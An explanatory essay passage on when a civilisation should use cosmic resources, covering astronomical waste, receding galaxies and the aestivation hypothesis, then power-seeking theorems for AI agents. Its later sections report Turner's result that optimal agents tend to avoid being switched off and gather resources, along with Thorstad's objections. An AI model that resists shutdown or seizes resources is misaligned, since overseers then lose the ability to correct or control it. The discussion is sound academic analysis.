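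Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of rapid technological progress, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. A year's delay loses only one of the billions of years for which galaxies last, whereas extinction loses all of them. If the galaxies stay useful for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of settlement. Bostrom's own figure is over ten million years.

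For someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, delaying the settlement is no loss to people alive today if none of them will see it. But if new medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to benefit, they need that medicine before they die. Bostrom concludes that on this view speed matters as well as safety. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste*, other writers now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction instead of the loss from delay.

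### Three galaxies a year

The expansion of space is speeding up, so a light signal sent today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part we can still reach or influence the "affectable universe". It extends 16.5 billion light years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

The region a civilisation could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3/(16.5 billion) of its volume each year, or one part in 5 billion, which amounts to about three galaxies.

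| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only about 55 galaxies |

The last 55 galaxies belong to the Local Group, which gravity holds together. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% would increase the expected number of galaxies by 2%, enough to make up for a delay of about 100 million years.

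This assumes that waiting is safe. If a civilisation confined to one planet has a one in a million chance of dying out each year, that risk reduces its expected future 5,000 times as fast as the loss of receding galaxies does. Ord notes that a civilisation spread over many planets and galaxies would be much harder to destroy. The risk of extinction may therefore give a civilisation on one planet a much stronger reason to set out early than the expansion of space does.

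In calculating his figures, Ord also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, these limits might not apply.

The burning of the stars may matter even less than the loss of galaxies. Ord calculates that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can convert 5.7% of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could do this would lose little by not catching starlight. Bostrom treats every second of starlight as an opportunity that never returns, like an hour in the life of the Go player. But if most of the energy stays in matter, a late civilisation can still use it.

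### Waiting for the cold

Some resources may even become more useful with time. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that this explains why we see no aliens. An old civilisation may have spread widely and then gone to sleep until the universe is colder. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

Their argument assumes that almost anything a civilisation values, such as happy minds or knowledge, requires computation. It then relies on four steps:

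1. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. Physicists call this Landauer's limit.
2. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it could run every step backwards. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to make blank memory.
3. In the far future, the coldest natural place to release the heat will be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its temperature is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, or 2.7 K, and it falls as space expands.
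4. The same energy will therefore erase more bits later.

At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, one joule can erase about 4 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will stop falling at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation that never cools. A joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power about a hundred times as much computation as the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

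In the long run the universe's temperature halves about every 12 billion years, so a stored joule doubles in value over that period, much like the wine that doubles in value every day. If the temperature had no floor and nothing else stopped the civilisation, it would always do better to wait. Because there is a floor, there is a date after which waiting brings no further gain.

The civilisation would still have to be extremely patient. A value that doubles every 12 billion years grows by only about one part in 17 billion each year. Under the waiting rule, a civilisation with a constant discount rate of even one part in 10 billion a year should spend its energy at once. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could hibernate or slow its own thinking, so that the wait seemed to take no time. That helps only if it discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time.

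The practical gain may also be far below 10³⁰. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects cause most of the errors in stored data, so further cooling does little to prevent them. If the civilisation started computing at that temperature, in about 270 billion years, each joule would power about 270 million times as much computation as it does now. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold.

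With no deadline, the civilisation should also work slowly, because hurrying would heat its computers and waste energy. When waste heat determines the computers' temperature, the total number of erasures possible with a fixed store of energy rises with the fourth root of the time taken. If the civilisation makes the energy last 10,000 times as long, it can perform ten times as many erasures.

### Why it may not need to wait

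Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the heat doesn't have to go into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer, and anything below its maximum entropy can absorb it.

Today's universe has many hot bodies near cold ones. An engine running between two such bodies can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the cold one. If the engine wastes nothing, the number of bits it can erase depends on the two bodies and not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation could erase the same number today or in a trillion years.

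Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting can help later, once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. Suppose all its matter is then at 300 K and the sky is at 3 K. In their model, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂),

where T₁ is the temperature of the matter and T₂ that of the sky. This is about 94 at once, but about 100,000 if the civilisation waits until the sky has cooled to 0.003 K. If it doesn't wait, its matter cools to the temperature of the sky. After that it can exploit only tiny differences as the sky cools further, and these add almost nothing.

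Even at that stage, the civilisation might not have to wait. It could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that as its cold body. Because it would still control the radiation, it could reverse the process later and wouldn't lose the benefit of a colder sky. It could repeat this as long as it had matter to build containers.

This objection removes the general reason to wait, but it doesn't give the civilisation a reason to use its resources quickly. The objection depends on engines that waste almost nothing. Sandberg and colleagues had already accepted that ordered matter could be used to erase information without using energy, but assumed that making such matter would usually take work. Both arguments use simplified physics, and Bennett and colleagues aren't sure that waiting would have any advantage in a more realistic model of the universe.

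Bennett and colleagues also point out that a computer has a best working speed. Faster operations create more friction, and slower ones leave more time for errors. If an operation that lasts τ seconds produces a/τ units of entropy through friction and bτ through errors, the total is smallest when τ = √(a/b). The same formula applies to the rat pressing its lever, except that the rat's loss from slowness comes from missed rewards.

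### Gathering early and spending late

Both sides agree that the civilisation should secure resources early, no matter when it plans to use them, but they disagree about what happens after that. In Sandberg and colleagues' account, the civilisation expands first, because an earlier launch reaches more matter, and then rests while machines guard its territory. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling sky as an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

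A year's delay in reaching distant galaxies puts one in 5 billion of them permanently out of reach. A year's delay in using stored energy increases how much it can do by about one part in 17 billion if Sandberg and colleagues are right, and makes no difference for now if Bennett and colleagues are right. So a civilisation can have some reason to collect energy quickly even if it has no reason to use it quickly.

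A patient civilisation can secure resources while it waits, because securing them needn't take much effort. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation could keep most of its activity in efficient local centres while using few resources to send probes and archives to nearby stars.

The civilisation can't go on for ever, however patient it is. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that living things could stretch a finite store of energy over endless time by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that eternal material life is implausible in any universe. If the temperature can't fall below some minimum, erasing a bit of information takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store allows only finitely many erasures. The civilisation is like the cake eater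 who doesn't discount, except that its slices can't shrink below a certain size. It therefore loses something by wasting energy in any period, even if it doesn't care when it uses the rest.

### Artificial agents and scarce resources

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied similar reasoning to artificial agents. Every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy, and an agent has a limited supply of each. Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal will therefore want to use these resources efficiently and acquire more of them. A machine that halves the energy it needs for each calculation can do twice as many calculations with the same amount of energy.

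This argument needs a goal that can always use more resources, but it doesn't need a deadline or a discount factor. A machine whose only goal is to prove one theorem, and which has endless time and ample energy, gains nothing by finishing early or saving energy. It has a reason to save energy only if it might otherwise run out.

An agent also doesn't always pursue what would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were safe, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An artificial agent could likewise value more energy without being willing to take it from people.

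Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make such claims precise by proving what is best for most possible goals. A simple example shows the role of patience. An agent can take a left-hand corridor to a single room, where it must stay for ever, or a right-hand corridor to three rooms, where it can choose one to stay in. Each corridor and room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

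With γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so it picks the corridor with the higher reward and goes right half the time. If it maximises average reward, only the final room matters. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right three quarters of the time. The more patient agent is more likely to keep its options open.

Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, random or not, and rearrange them among the places in every possible way. If the options on the right include an exact copy of those on the left, going right is better in at least as many arrangements as going left. This holds for every discount factor, but few realistic environments have such exact copies.

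A less demanding result covers agents that maximise average reward. It implies that, under most arrangements of rewards, such an agent does best to avoid being switched off, because once off it can't reach any other outcome. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting outcomes within reach.

These theorems cover agents that act optimally in a fully observable world with finitely many states. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Like the Go player, an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to start soon.

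### Counting sheep

Thorstad's sharpest objection is that these results depend on how one counts outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards would make it best for the agent to enter Dreamland.

If the single room on the left of the corridors is replaced by ten rooms for counting sheep, the best room is on the left in 10 cases out of 13. Either designers could make dangerous agents harmless by offering them such rooms, or a sensible agent would see that all ten are much the same. If the agent can treat the ten rooms as one, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of states in a model.

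Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on rearrangements of them. If being switched off has the highest reward, the agent will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements would make it resist. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements aren't equally likely in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards, but they think rewards without bad side effects may be hard to specify. To predict how an agent will behave, we would need to know which goals its training tends to produce.

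Keeping options open also needn't involve taking power from people. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could remove some of those options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

### A discount rate applied to the past

A patient agent may wait a trillion years for a better use of its energy, but impatience may lead to equally strange behaviour. Carl Shulman suggested in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that if an AI discounts by 5% a year and applies the same rate to the past, it should spend almost everything it has on trying to travel back in time.

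If the discounting rule is extended to the past with γ = 0.95 per year, a reward is worth more the earlier it was received. One point received 1,000 years ago would be worth 0.95⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10²², points today. If the AI had a one in a trillion chance of delivering that point, it should give up as many as 19 billion points now to try. It should accept still worse odds for a point received earlier than that.

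Shulman's argument applies only to an agent that cares more about earlier dates simply because they are earlier, and whose preference has no starting point. In most models, the discounted sum begins with the present reward, so the past gets no weight. A designer could also give every past date the same weight as today. If an agent discounts only because a reward might vanish before anyone collects it, the weight is a probability and can't exceed 1.
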